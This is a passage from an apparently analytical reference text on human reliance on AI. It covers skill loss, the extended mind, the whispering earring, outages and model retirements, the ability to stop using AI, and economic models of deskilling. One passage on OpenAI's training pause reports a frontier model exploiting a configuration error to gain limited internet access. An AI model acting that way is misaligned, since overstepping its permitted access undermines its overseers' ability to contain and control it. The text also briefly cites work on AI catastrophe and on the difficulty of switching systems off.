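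Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) applies this outlook to current AI systems. He argues that humans have always built hybrid thinking systems out of brains, bodies and tools, and that people who fear AI will empty their minds often wrongly assume that the mind used to work alone.

If that is right, testing the reviewer without her AI is like testing Otto without his notebook. The test would also be arbitrary, because her employer would still let her use a legal database, a search function and a printed checklist, and she would still rely on reading, which is itself a technology she had to learn. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warned that writing would weaken people's memories. He may have been right, but few people would give up writing for a better memory. Someone who defends unaided ability has to explain why AI should be removed when these other tools are not.

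The reviewer may also be gaining a different skill. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) describes an eight-year-old who made a song in an afternoon with ChatGPT and the music generator Suno. She did not learn to compose, but she learned to direct the tools and to tell when the lyrics didn't express what she meant. Rousse and Scapini call the adult version "orchestration expertise", the ability to guide, judge and take responsibility for work that one may not be able to do alone. On this view, the reviewer's old skill is becoming obsolete, as basket-weaving did, and a more useful one is replacing it.

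### Replies to the extended-mind argument

Choosing to remove the AI in a test is not arbitrary, because she might actually lose it. Its vendor can raise the price, change the system in an update or go out of business, whereas her ability to read doesn't depend on a vendor. The extended-mind theory also doesn't imply that a hybrid of person and tool will keep working after losing one of its parts. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, losing it resembles a brain injury, and he has good reason to ask how he would cope.

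Clark and Chalmers also set conditions on what counts as part of a mind. Otto always has his notebook with him and trusts its contents without checking them. A contract AI that makes five errors in every hundred clauses is not reliable enough for that kind of trust, and Clark wants people to get better at judging when to rely on these systems. But the more carefully the reviewer checks her AI, the more it resembles a colleague rather than Otto's notebook.

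Duncan Pritchard accepts that a tool can become part of a person's cognitive abilities, but he sets a stricter condition than Clark and Chalmers do. In *Cognitive Ability and the Extended Cognition Thesis* (2010), he argues that the tool must be properly integrated into her cognitive character, so that her successes with it are to a significant degree her own. His later work on education treats the development of intellectual character as the main goal. Intellectual virtues, such as curiosity and care with evidence, govern how a person uses all her abilities, including those that depend on technology. For example, a reviewer with an excellent AI could still be too incurious to ask why it approved an unusual clause.

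This answer implies that a person must keep whatever she needs to use the tool well, though it does not show that she must stay able to review contracts without it. Rousse and Scapini reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They compare learning a trade to climbing a ladder and using AI to taking a lift, and they doubt that a person who takes the lift will know what to do at the top. People have traditionally gained the judgement needed to direct AI in the junior jobs that AI may now be eliminating. Rousse and Scapini want apprenticeships rebuilt, partly with AI, so that novices still gain experience.

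Richardson and colleagues claim, more radically, that intelligence is the process of attempting, failing and revising, and that the finished product is only a trace of it. If so, a tool that carries out this process for a learner saves her effort but also removes the activity that constitutes her ability and develops it.

This combines two claims that need different support. The claim that people usually acquire skills by exercising them is causal, and experiments can test it. Richardson and colleagues admit that most of the studies so far measure short-term effects, and that no randomised trial has followed people over the years in which such abilities develop. The claim that some abilities *are* the process is conceptual, and it is most plausible where people value the activity itself. Ferdman borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who points out that reaching the summit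 of Everest by helicopter lacks the value of climbing it. The reviewer's client, by contrast, wants a sound contract and does not mind who or what found the faults.

A defender of the extended mind could reply that the process still happens, only now in the reviewer and her AI together. But according to Richardson and colleagues, one feature of the process is that it changes whoever does the work, so that they approach the next problem differently. They note that the internal settings of deployed AI systems typically stay fixed between releases. When such an AI does all the hard work on a contract, the reviewer learns little because she did not do it, and the AI's settings do not change, so the pair may do the job very well and be no better at the next one. Developers can retrain a system on many users' sessions, but any improvement then belongs to the vendor's product, and the reviewer loses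 it if she loses access to that product.

### The whispering earring

So far the help has been imperfect, so it is easy to find reasons to keep one's own judgement. Scott Alexander (2012) imagines help without that flaw in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, a short story on his blog. In it, a magical earring whispers advice to whoever wears it. Its first advice is always "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, the earring never repeats it and starts advising her on her decisions.

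The earring's advice is always better than what the wearer would have come up with herself, and it serves her own happiness rather than an outside goal. At first it advises her only on major decisions. Later it tells her what to eat for breakfast, and eventually it directs single muscle movements in a language of hisses and clicks that she obeys by reflex. The records of 274 wearers show none who regretted following the advice. Most became rich and much loved, with large, happy families. Priests preparing their bodies for burial found that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in deliberate thought, had wasted away. A visiting sage questions the earring for two hours, takes it off and recommends locking it in the deepest vault.

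The earring is right to advise its own removal, yet it is also right every time afterwards. A reader who commented on the story suggested that this is possible because the wearer's decision-making might have grown without the earring. The earring's advice only has to be "better than what she would have thought of herself", and that standard falls as her judgement declines.

A real AI could always give its user better advice than her own judgement would and still leave her worse off than if she had never used it. Suppose we could score decisions out of 100. A woman who starts at 60 and decides for herself gains three points a year, reaching 90 after ten years. If she follows an adviser instead, her own judgement loses three points a year and ends at 30. The adviser always scores ten points higher than she would on her own at that moment, so its advice falls from 70 to 40. Before the end of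 the second year, the advice she follows is worse than the decisions she would have been making without an adviser. Alexander's wearers fare better, since their lives go abnormally well.

Even when the advice remains excellent, some people lose more than others by relying on it. One commenter wanted to be a scientist who had mastered the subject, and to solve Sudoku puzzles by working them out. No adviser can achieve such goals for someone, because doing the thinking is part of what the person wants. Another commenter did not care who or what was living such a successful life, as long as someone was. Alexander asked her whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that ate her brain, absorbed her goals and then lived a similar but better life.

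Another commenter complained that the wasted brain makes the earring rather easy to refuse. He imagined "Consequence Glasses" that change how things look and taste according to their effects, so that swindlers look like swindlers and salad tastes wonderful. A knob controls the strength, and the wearer makes every choice herself. She would come to depend on the glasses and might stop working out for herself whether people were lying to her, but it is much harder to say what she has lost. If she can still cope with the knob turned down, perhaps she has lost very little.

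### Has the wearer lost anything she values?

The 2026 LessWrong essay *contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring* defends the earring, arguing that nothing in the story shows the wearers' values changing. They still love their families and pursue their goals, only more competently. If they live coherent lives after their brains have withered, the earring must now hold the memories and plans that their brains once held. In that case, the essay argues, the earring has moved them to better hardware rather than killed them, and readers who object are prejudiced in favour of brain tissue.

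The author compares the earring to the stimulants he takes for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The drugs help him do what he already wanted to do, and he endorses their effect even when he is off them. He adds that people already delegate a great deal, since nobody consciously works out the muscle movements needed to pronounce a word. He reads the earring's first advice as an honest warning to people who would regard the process as a kind of death.

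One commenter answered that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied the moves of Stockfish, a chess program, he would win more games but play less chess. Another objected that the earring makes better decisions than the wearer would have made, so it is a poor candidate for a copy of her. The author replied that he does not value the struggle of deciding for its own sake, and that he would give it up as gladly as his depression.

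He is entitled to that preference, and nothing in the story shows that it is mistaken. But the comparison with stimulants supports a different kind of help from the earring's. A person on stimulants, unlike the earring's wearer, still does the work himself and can stop taking them to compare the two states. The author's conclusion also depends on the earring never coming off, because removing it would also remove whatever has moved into it. He concedes that current AI systems differ from the earring because they are neither perfectly competent nor reliably aligned with their users' values. A vendor can also switch them off.

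### Surroundings that discourage practice

Shannon Vallor's *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) concerns skills that people may lose without choosing to, whereas the earring's wearers at least chose to keep it on. She argues that moral virtue depends on skills that people build through repeated practice, such as noticing what another person needs or judging when to make an exception to a rule. Her examples include machines taking over decisions in war and robots taking over care of the sick and old. A son who leaves his mother's care to a robot may avoid exhausting work but miss the experience that would have taught him patience. Vallor thinks technology could also strengthen moral skills, for instance by relieving carers of burdens that make them resentful.

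Ferdman uses a similar idea to separate skills people can lose without harm from those they can't. She thinks losing basket-weaving or even coding may be harmless, because it frees time for other things. But she argues that people live well partly by developing core capacities, which include thinking, forming relationships, creating and exercising willpower. She compares these capacities to virtues, so the evidence from Cash and colleagues that basic abilities such as working memory are hard to change does not settle whether people could lose the core capacities.

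Ferdman's main example is an AI assistant that plans a person's life. Someone who asks it how to fill a free hour, handle a quarrel or find a career may get good advice that fits her values. Ferdman thinks the user still loses something, because she starts following plans instead of making them. She gets less practice in deciding between options and fitting them together. If a plan fails, she can blame the assistant and learn nothing.

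Ferdman thinks that telling ordinary people to use AI assistants less asks them to be "virtuous superheroes", a phrase she takes from Carl Mitcham. She calls an environment *capacity-hostile* when it offers few occasions to exercise a capacity and discourages people from looking for others. The reviewer works in such an environment because her company has raised her load from six contracts a day to twenty. She knows she should read each contract before looking at the AI's list, but if she did, she would finish at midnight.

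Chen (2025), in *Beyond Tools*, makes a related argument about schools. He treats AI as part of the "epistemic infrastructure", the systems through which people produce, check and share knowledge. Some of these systems, such as weather forecasting, generally serve their users because most people involved want accurate predictions. Social media platforms often serve users badly because companies design them to hold attention. Chen examines two AI systems for teachers and concludes that they tend to put efficiency ahead of teachers' control over their own knowledge and may encourage bad long-term habits.

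These arguments explain why advice to individuals often fails, but they make it hard to say when an environment has become hostile. Ferdman accepts that washing machines remove drudgery and that someone who hands over their planning may develop the same capacities elsewhere. She worries about the combined effect of many such tools, though she calls the evidence that phones have already weakened young people's everyday skills tentative. Her theory also rests on a contested view of the good life. A person who hates planning may deny that doing less of it makes their life poorer.

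### Would the person endorse the reliance?

One way to respect such differences is to let people decide which kinds of reliance they want. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how its AI system Claude should behave, says that "acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, a user may want working code without wanting to learn how to write it. The situation is different if she has said that she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is not in her interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

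The test handles many of the earlier cases well. It permits the stimulants and the short-sighted person's glasses, and it rules out a tutor solving the Sudoku for someone who wants to solve it herself. It also requires more than momentary satisfaction, so an employee who enjoys finishing early might still reject the arrangement once she considered its effect on her skill. But in practice Claude has to guess from what a user types what she would endorse, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how often people come back.

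A deeper problem is that reliance may change the judgement a person uses to endorse it. Ferdman argues that people learn to value mastery by acquiring it, so someone whose skill stays shallow cannot fully see what she is missing. A trainee who has always accepted the AI's list may sincerely say, after careful thought, that close reading is tedious and she is glad to be rid of it. The senior lawyer, who knows what close reading is like when one is good at it, would disagree. The 274 earring wearers without regrets are the extreme case, because the earring had replaced the reflection that might have led them to regret wearing it.

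Asking people before they begin doesn't solve this. A beginner doesn't yet have the skill and may be no better at imagining its value than she will be later. The test works better for an experienced reviewer, who can answer before using the AI and again after a month without it, much as the man with ADHD can judge his drugs both on and off them. The trainee who began with AI can't make this comparison, because she never learned to work without it. She could talk to people who did, though they may overrate a skill that took them years to learn.

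The test also cannot throw out every judgement that reliance has shaped. Teachers change what their pupils value, and a violinist's love of difficult music comes largely from her training. MacIntyre's child, too, endorses her upbringing by standards she learned from it. But her upbringing also taught her to question those standards and the people who taught them. The violinist can explain what she hears that a beginner does not, and she can stop playing. Similarly, a reviewer's approval of her AI deserves more weight if she can still find some of its mistakes and could work without it if she changed her mind.

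## What it means to be able to leave

A reviewer can be good at reading contracts and still be unable to give up her AI. Her company may have thrown away its old checklists, or her fee may be too low to cover the extra hours she would need without the AI. A test of her unaided skill would not reveal either problem.

The definition below is this reference's own synthesis, not an established one. A person is able to leave an AI-assisted practice for a given length of time if she has:

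- enough unaided skill to reach an acceptable standard
- the judgement to tell when to stop relying on the AI
- the records, tools, time and permission to work another way
- the means to bear the cost
- the willingness to do it when she has good reason.

More of one part can partly make up for less of another. A very skilled reviewer, for example, needs less time. But someone who lacks any one part cannot leave, however much she has of the others.

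### What each part requires

People need only do acceptable work without the AI, because if they had to match it, nobody could leave an AI that was better than they were. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article about halting AI systems, proposes a similar standard for hospitals, banks and utilities. They would have a duty to keep essential services going when an AI is interrupted, but only at a defined minimum, such as enough to triage patients or authorise payments. For contract review, the minimum might be finding 65 of every 100 faulty clauses. A trainee who has always worked with the AI may find only 35 without it. She cannot leave yet, even if she is eager to try and her employer gives her a checklist, full pay and a month without deadlines.

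Judgement matters most when the AI gets worse without stopping. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that from 1 December 2026 Google routes requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones. Software that uses the older models keeps working, but its answers may change. Suppose a contract tool runs on one of the older models, and the newer model handles leases badly. A skilled reviewer with time, permission and savings could review the leases herself, but she won't if she still trusts the tool because of its past record. She would not need this judgement in an outage, because the tool would stop answering.

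Another reviewer may have the skill and judgement but keep all her notes on clients' side agreements in her chats with the AI. When Claude failed on 29 September 2026, Anthropic asked people who were signed in not to sign out, because many users could not sign in. It later warned that some messages from the previous hour might not have been saved (Claude Status, *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API*, 2026). The reviewer also may not be allowed to send out a contract without the AI if her company's insurer covers only contracts that it has checked.

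Working without AI can cost too much even when everything else is in place. Suppose a freelance reviewer charges $60 a contract and has expenses of $500 a day. With the AI she reviews twenty contracts a day and takes in $1,200. Alone she reviews six and takes in $360, so she loses $140 a day. She could do this for a week but not for a year. Organisations can face the same problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational disaster, notes that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to switch off a system but still find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. The paper argues that the important question is whether people can reverse the delegation in practice, rather than whether they keep a nominal right to withdraw.

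Willingness may seem out of place in a list of abilities, since people can do many things they don't want to do. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes between what people do and what they are able to do. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he compares a rich person who fasts with a poor person who starves. Both go without food, but only the rich person could choose to eat. Similarly, a reviewer who is able to work alone may rationally keep using the AI because it finds more faults.

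She therefore needs to be willing to work alone if the AI failed or became untrustworthy, though she need not want to do so today. An experienced reviewer who meets every other requirement lacks this willingness if he would let contracts go out unread rather than go back to reading them himself. Some software developers are already unwilling to work without AI.

Sen's distinction fits skills badly in one respect. A rich person who fasts for a week can still eat afterwards, but a reviewer who never works without AI may lose the ability to do so. She has to work without it now and then to keep that ability.

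### An hour, a month or for good

How long a person can spend relearning depends on how long the AI is unavailable and whether the work can wait. On 3 September 2026, several large AI services failed within hours of each other. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI logged errors across ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex from 14:58 to 16:55 UTC, and Anthropic logged a problem with several Claude models from 13:26 to 16:16. The two incidents overlapped for 78 minutes. xAI logged an incident with Grok the same day, while Google posted no official outage notice for Gemini. Over 90 days, such failures totalled roughly eight hours for ChatGPT and thirteen for Claude, less than one per cent of the period.

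A short absence of AI requires either almost no unaided skill or skill that is ready at once, depending on whether the work can wait. Most contract reviewers can wait out an hour without AI, but a doctor reading the scan of a patient with a suspected stroke cannot, and even a day to relearn the skill would be far too long.

OpenAI had to manage without some uses of its best models for longer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company paused training of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error in September to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as resuming both training and "internal inference", meaning its own running of the models, on 1 October. Neither report mentions customers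 losing access. OpenAI had taken a similar step in July, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It says it immediately paused runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code. OpenAI says that meeting its stricter security standards caused great cost and delays to research, but it was able to stop because it could withstand the delays.

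A reviewer whose skill has faded might need two weeks of practice to regain an acceptable standard. If she lost her AI for eleven days, she would get it back before she reached that standard.

If the AI is gone for a month, she has time to relearn, but her workload becomes the main problem. Suppose twenty contracts arrive on each of twenty working days, for a total of 400. She reviews three a day during her two weeks of relearning and six a day after that, so she finishes 90 and leaves 310. Even if she had kept all her skill, she would have finished only 120. Her company needs a way to pick out the contracts that cannot wait.

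When people stop using AI for good, a long relearning time matters less, because six months is a small part of a career if someone else can do the work in the meantime. It matters more whether the slower work can pay year after year and whether newcomers can still learn it. Researchers can use mathematical models to calculate a threshold below which returning to unaided work no longer makes sense.

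In most permanent withdrawals in 2026, customers lost a particular model rather than AI as a whole. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains that OpenAI gave six months' notice before removing these models from its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses them. On the shutdown date, requests to the models start returning an error, and versions that customers have trained further on their own data stop working. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for the text a company sends and more than twice as much for the text it gets back.

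A company whose contract tool used GPT-5 mini would have to pay more, find a cheaper model or go without. It would also have to check any new model. Six months is plenty of time for that if the company still has people who can judge contracts. Otherwise, it has to recruit or train them in that time too.

### Bargaining power and being at someone's mercy

OpenAI's planned withdrawal from the coding tool Cursor shows how a supplier can hold power over users without ever cutting them off. In August 2026, the rocket and AI company SpaceX bought Cursor. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop providing its models to the tool, and proposed 12 November as the end date. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, citing its experience with Elon Musk's companies.

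The cutoff never happened. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI extended access when the deadline came and announced a new agreement on 2 December. By then SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build. Even if the cutoff had gone ahead, developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the tool by paying OpenAI directly.

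Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) helps explain why the ability to leave can be valuable even to people who stay. Hirschman argued that when a company or organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). Complaints carry more weight when the people making them could credibly leave. A company whose reviewers could manage for a month without AI can more easily refuse a price rise or insist that the vendor fix the AI's errors on leases.

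But Hirschman was mostly thinking of customers who leave for a rival. Someone who switches to another AI may not need to be able to work without one, and some products make switching easy. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports Grok Build's stated commitment to supporting models from various companies so that users can choose. That choice gives customers some power over each supplier, but it helps less when several suppliers fail together. The National CIO Review's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages* notes that the September failures left companies with fewer AI options to fall back on.

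A single reviewer also has little bargaining power, because a vendor with millions of users will hardly notice if she leaves. Hirschman warned that easy exit can weaken complaints, since the customers who care most about quality may be the first to go. If the best reviewers stop using a poor contract-review AI and read the contracts themselves, the vendor loses the people most likely to notice the AI's mistakes, while their less skilled colleagues keep using it.

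In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. On this view, even well-treated people are unfree unless they are protected from other people's unchecked power.

OpenAI treated Cursor's users fairly considerately. It gave them the longest notice its contract allowed, about eleven weeks, and in the end they kept their access. But the users had no part in the dispute, and the outcome depended on a deal between two companies. Developers who could have moved to another model, or written code without AI for a while, had less to fear from the decision.

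Pettit's idea also covers only part of the problem. A software fault can stop a reviewer from working even when no one has power over her, and a vendor that stops selling a service is not obviously interfering with her as a master interferes with a slave. A contract with long notice periods limits a vendor's power over her even if her skill stays the same. And a highly skilled reviewer is still subject to her employer if it orders her to follow the AI.

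*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) addresses a concern close to Pettit's. It assesses AI governance with tests drawn from political theory, one of which is whether people have "contestatory control", the practical ability to challenge, review and override decisions that affect them. The paper also argues that governance depends on overseers who can evaluate AI systems independently, and who therefore need skills much like those of the people who audit a contract AI.

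### When the group can leave but its members cannot

A company can be able to stop relying on AI even if most of its employees could not do so individually. If eight of its forty contract reviewers regularly work without AI, they could handle the most urgent contracts during a month-long outage while the others relearned how to work without it. Professions can keep an ability in the same way, as long as enough members have it and others can call on them.

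A plan to hire people if an AI fails is less secure than it looks if many companies count on the same people. Ten companies might each plan to hire the same few retired lawyers in an emergency. Each plan would work if only that company lost its AI, but not if all ten used the same AI and lost it on the same day.

A profession can also lose an ability even when each member chooses sensibly. Suppose a month without AI would cost 100 reviewers $1 million in total, and ten reviewers who could still work alone would prevent the loss. If such a month has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, the average yearly loss is $50,000. Keeping ten reviewers in practice costs $2,000 a year each, or $20,000 in total, so it is worthwhile for the group. But each of the ten contributes about $5,000 of the benefit, and if all 100 share that equally, she gets back $50 for the $2,000 she spends. Unless the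 others pay them to practise, all ten have good reason to stop.

Relearning a skill can take much longer when a whole profession has lost it, because there may be no colleagues left to ask for help. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that a society that delegated a capability to AI for ten years would need centuries of practice without AI to recover it. This figure follows from the model's assumptions and has not been tested in a real society. A trainee can learn contract review from a senior lawyer in about two years, so centuries seems much too long for that skill. But if no senior lawyer were left to teach it, the profession would have to rebuild the skill from books, old contracts and its own mistakes, which could take far longer than two years.

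### Why we don't worry about leaving writing or electricity

Requiring that people be able to leave a technology can seem absurd when the technology is an old one. Nobody expects an accountant to keep a company's books in her head in case writing disappears. A modern city could not function for long without electricity, yet few people think its residents should practise living without it. If this dependence is acceptable, why should a reviewer spend hours preserving a skill that her AI has replaced?

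The objection is right that dependence alone is no reason to keep an old skill. Whether one is worth keeping depends largely on how often the aid makes errors, who controls its supply, how much harm its loss would do and what could replace it. A simple calculation shows how these features combine. Let *p* be the chance of losing the AI for a month in a given year, *H* the harm if nobody could do the work during that month, and *s* the share of this harm that substitutes would prevent. Let *E* be the yearly harm from AI errors that only a practised reviewer would catch, and *k* the yearly cost of keeping her in practice. If her skill would prevent all the harm that substitutes don't, it is worth keeping when

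p(1 − s)H + E > k

The table uses invented figures in which *H* is $200,000 and *k* is $8,000.

| Situation | Chance of losing the AI (p) | Harm substitutes prevent (s) | Harm from errors (E) | Yearly value of keeping the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's contract AI, with good rivals | 10% | 80% | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| A much more accurate AI, with good rivals | 10% | 80% | $1,000 | $5,000 |
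| A much more accurate AI whose rivals fail when it does | 10% | 10% | $1,000 | $19,000 |
| The same AI, running on the company's own computers | 1% | 10% | $1,000 | $2,800 |

The skill is less worth keeping in the second row because the AI is more accurate, but it is well worth keeping in the third, where the AI is equally accurate but the substitutes are poor. In the last row the company controls its own supply, so it has little reason to practice. Companies can already get some of this protection. TecAdmin notes that an open model, which anyone can download, never gets retired if it runs on the user's own server. But the company still has to maintain the server, and the model makes the same errors wherever it runs.

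Writing carries little of either risk, because no company can withdraw it, and words on paper don't change or introduce new mistakes that only a trained memory could catch. Electricity supports the objection less well, because suppliers can fail, and people do prepare where a failure would be deadly. Hospitals prepare by keeping generators rather than by training doctors to work by candlelight, so being able to leave a supplier need not mean being able to leave the technology.

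It is uncertain whether contract AI will become more like electricity. More accurate systems and more suppliers would reduce the need for unaided skill. But a failure may also do more harm as reliance spreads, because there will be fewer skilled colleagues to step in. The calculation also depends on *p*, which is hard to estimate for rare events such as a long failure of every large AI service. And it leaves out Pettit's worry about living at another's mercy, which could be a reason to keep the skill even when the calculation shows it is not worth the money.

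Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues call dependence on AI *governable* when people can observe it, when it suits the person's role, and when it lets people keep or develop the abilities they still need. People can then hand some tasks to the AI with little loss, but they must remain able to do others themselves because someone has to interpret the AI's output, challenge it, take over from it or answer for the result.

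This differs from the ability to leave. A reviewer may need to question the AI's verdicts every day even if it never becomes unavailable, while a clerk who uses AI to format contracts may never need to format one by hand. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues do not decide which abilities people should keep, but the calculation above can help with that choice. Using it, the reviewer might choose to stay able to find a bad liability cap and let go of the skill of drafting routine notices.

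Their requirement that dependence be observable is also hard to meet. A company that never watches its reviewers work without AI does not know how dependent they are, even if they could all still do the job.

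## Mathematical models of rational reliance and skill loss

How much the contract reviewer uses her AI this year affects how skilled she is next year, which in turn affects how much she gains from using it then. Several papers from 2026 describe this loop with equations. Their models start from the assumption that using AI erodes skill, so they can't be evidence that it does, but they can show what would follow, such as whether a well-informed person would still use the AI and how hard it would be for her to go back to working without it.

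### Choosing AI while expecting to lose skill

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a worker with skill S who does a share u of her work with AI. Her output is

(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

The first term is what she produces by herself, and the rest is what she produces with the AI. α is the help the AI gives anyone, whatever their skill. β measures how much the assisted work benefits from the worker's own skill, and γ makes the AI less useful as she extends it to more of her work. Her skill changes at the rate

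κ[S̄(1 − u) − S]

S̄ is her full skill, and κ is how fast she learns and forgets. Her skill moves towards S̄ if she never uses AI, and towards three quarters of S̄ if she uses it for a quarter of her work.

When β is 1, the AI adds the same amount to anyone's output, and the first formula simplifies to S + αu − γu². Suppose S̄, α and γ are all 1, κ is 0.3 a year, and the worker starts with full skill. Suppose also that she discounts future output at a rate δ of 0.1 a year, which Caosun and Aral treat as planning for a ten-year career.

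Using the AI a little more raises her output today at a rate of 1 − 2u, but it also reduces her skill. A unit of skill is worth 1/(δ + κ), or 2.5 units of output, to her. She would lose 0.3 more units of skill a year by doing all her work with AI than by doing none of it with AI, and that lost skill is worth 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 units of output. She therefore increases her use until 1 − 2u equals 0.75, at u = 0.125.

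The table compares her choice with never using AI, and with the choice of a manager who discounts the future at 0.33 a year because he expects to stay in his post for about three years.

| | No AI | Worker chooses | Manager chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 0 | 0.125 | 0.262 |
| Output at the start | 1 | 1.109 | 1.193 |
| Skill in the long run | 1 | 0.875 | 0.738 |
| Output in the long run | 1 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
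| Years until output drops below 1 | – | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| Total value to the worker | 10 | 10.16 | 9.97 |

The worker who chooses for herself eventually produces less than if she had never used AI, an outcome Caosun and Aral call *steady-state loss*. Her choice is still rational, because she gains nearly 11 per cent at the start, loses under 2 per cent a year much later, and cares more about the earlier years. If she cared about all years equally, the hidden price would be 1 and she would not use this AI at all.

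With these settings, steady-state loss occurs only when α is between 0.75 and 1.25. She would not use a weaker AI, and a stronger one adds enough to keep her output above 1 even after her skill has declined.

The manager's choice leaves the worker worse off over her whole career, by her own reckoning, than she would have been without the AI. Caosun and Aral call this the *augmentation trap*. A worker who sets her own AI use can't fall into it, because she could choose not to use the AI. The manager can put her in it because he benefits from the early output and leaves before most of the loss occurs. By his own discounting, his total is 3.24, compared with 3.03 without AI.

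In this example, an impatient manager creates a trap only by discounting the future at more than 0.3 a year. A patient employer can also create one if the worker's skill has value to her outside the job, for example in finding another job. If the employer ignores that value and sets u at 0.125, the worker is in the trap once the outside value of her skill exceeds a sixth of its value in her current work.

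These totals count all of the output as the worker's own benefit. A salaried reviewer might gain nothing from the extra output in the early years and still lose skill, which would make the trap easier to fall into than the table suggests.

When β is below 1, the AI helps the least skilled people most, so they use it most and lose skill fastest. In an extreme example from Caosun and Aral, workers who start below a skill level of about 1.67 end with no skill, while those who start above it reach full skill, which is 5. If the manager's horizon is slightly shorter, this dividing line rises, and a worker who would have become an expert can instead end up depending on the AI entirely. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) uses a different model and also finds that skills can polarise in the long run.

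### Tipping points when people follow results

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models someone who adjusts their AI use according to recent results. For example, a reviewer who notices that the AI did better than she did last month gives it more contracts this month. This behavior is more likely than planning AI use over a whole career, which few people do.

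Her skill θ and the share p of tasks she gives to the AI both run from 0 to 1. The AI has a fixed skill θₐ, and Δ measures how strongly skill decays on the tasks she hands over. Her skill changes at the rate

θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

In the square brackets, the first term is what she learns from the tasks she does herself, and the second is what she forgets because of the others. Meanwhile, p rises or falls in proportion to

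p(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

The squared terms are her expected errors and the AI's, so she delegates more whenever the AI makes smaller errors than she does.

If she always delegated the same share of her tasks, her skill would settle at the same level wherever she started. For example, if Δ were 2 and she always delegated a tenth of her tasks, her skill would settle at about 0.82. But once she adjusts p to her results, only two outcomes are stable. Either she becomes fully skilled and delegates nothing, or she loses her skill and delegates everything.

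A tipping point separates these outcomes. If the AI has a skill of 0.5 and the decay is 2, the tipping point is where she also has a skill of 0.5 and delegates one third of her tasks. There she learns as fast as she forgets and does as well as the AI, so her skill and the share she delegates stay the same. If she delegates 40 per cent at the same skill, she forgets slightly faster than she learns and falls behind the AI, so she delegates more and forgets faster still. If she delegates 30 per cent, she learns slightly faster than she forgets, overtakes the AI, takes back some of its tasks, and eventually works without it.

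A better AI pushes more people towards the low-skill outcome. If the AI's skill is 0.6, the tipping point moves to a skill of 0.6 and a delegated share of a quarter. The reviewer with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 30 per cent would have become an expert with the weaker AI but loses her skill with this one. The better AI outperforms her for longer, so she keeps delegating tasks when she would otherwise have been taking them back. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the low-skill region never shrinks as the AI improves. They also find that the period in which AI seems to be helping gets longer, so good results are a poor way to tell early whether people are losing skill.

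The less skill a person has, the less she has to delegate before she becomes dependent on AI, so beginners are most at risk. Even a highly skilled person becomes dependent if she starts by delegating nearly everything.

Huang and Vishnoi conclude that using AI can make someone's work worse in the long run than if she had never had it. Their conclusion assumes that anyone who practises alone eventually becomes perfect and that the AI never does, which is becoming harder to assume. An AI may be better at finding faulty clauses than a contract reviewer could ever become, and if so, the contracts are better checked when she hands everything over to it. She still loses the ability to check them herself, but whether that matters depends on how likely she is to need it.

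### Why a population may not go back

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models many people who copy each other's choice to work alone or use AI. Someone who works alone gets a benefit equal to their skill, which ranges from 0 to 1, while someone who uses AI gets a fixed benefit b regardless of skill. From time to time, each person may copy the choice of a randomly chosen colleague, and is more likely to do so if the colleague's benefit is higher. Skill grows towards 1 in people who work alone and shrinks towards 0 in people who use AI.

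A population of experts adopts AI only when b is greater than 1, because until then a lone AI user earns less than her colleagues. Without skill erosion, the population would stop using AI as soon as b fell below 1, but with erosion it keeps using it until b falls to 0.32 in one of Lambiotte's cases and 0.49 in the other.

The gap arises because someone has to be the first to stop using AI. Suppose everyone has used AI for years and one reviewer stops. At first she has almost no skill and earns almost nothing, so nobody wants to copy her, and she is tempted to go back to AI. If she persists, her skill and earnings recover. Lambiotte shows that working without AI spreads only if the average skill of people like her, over the time they hold out, is higher than what AI users earn.

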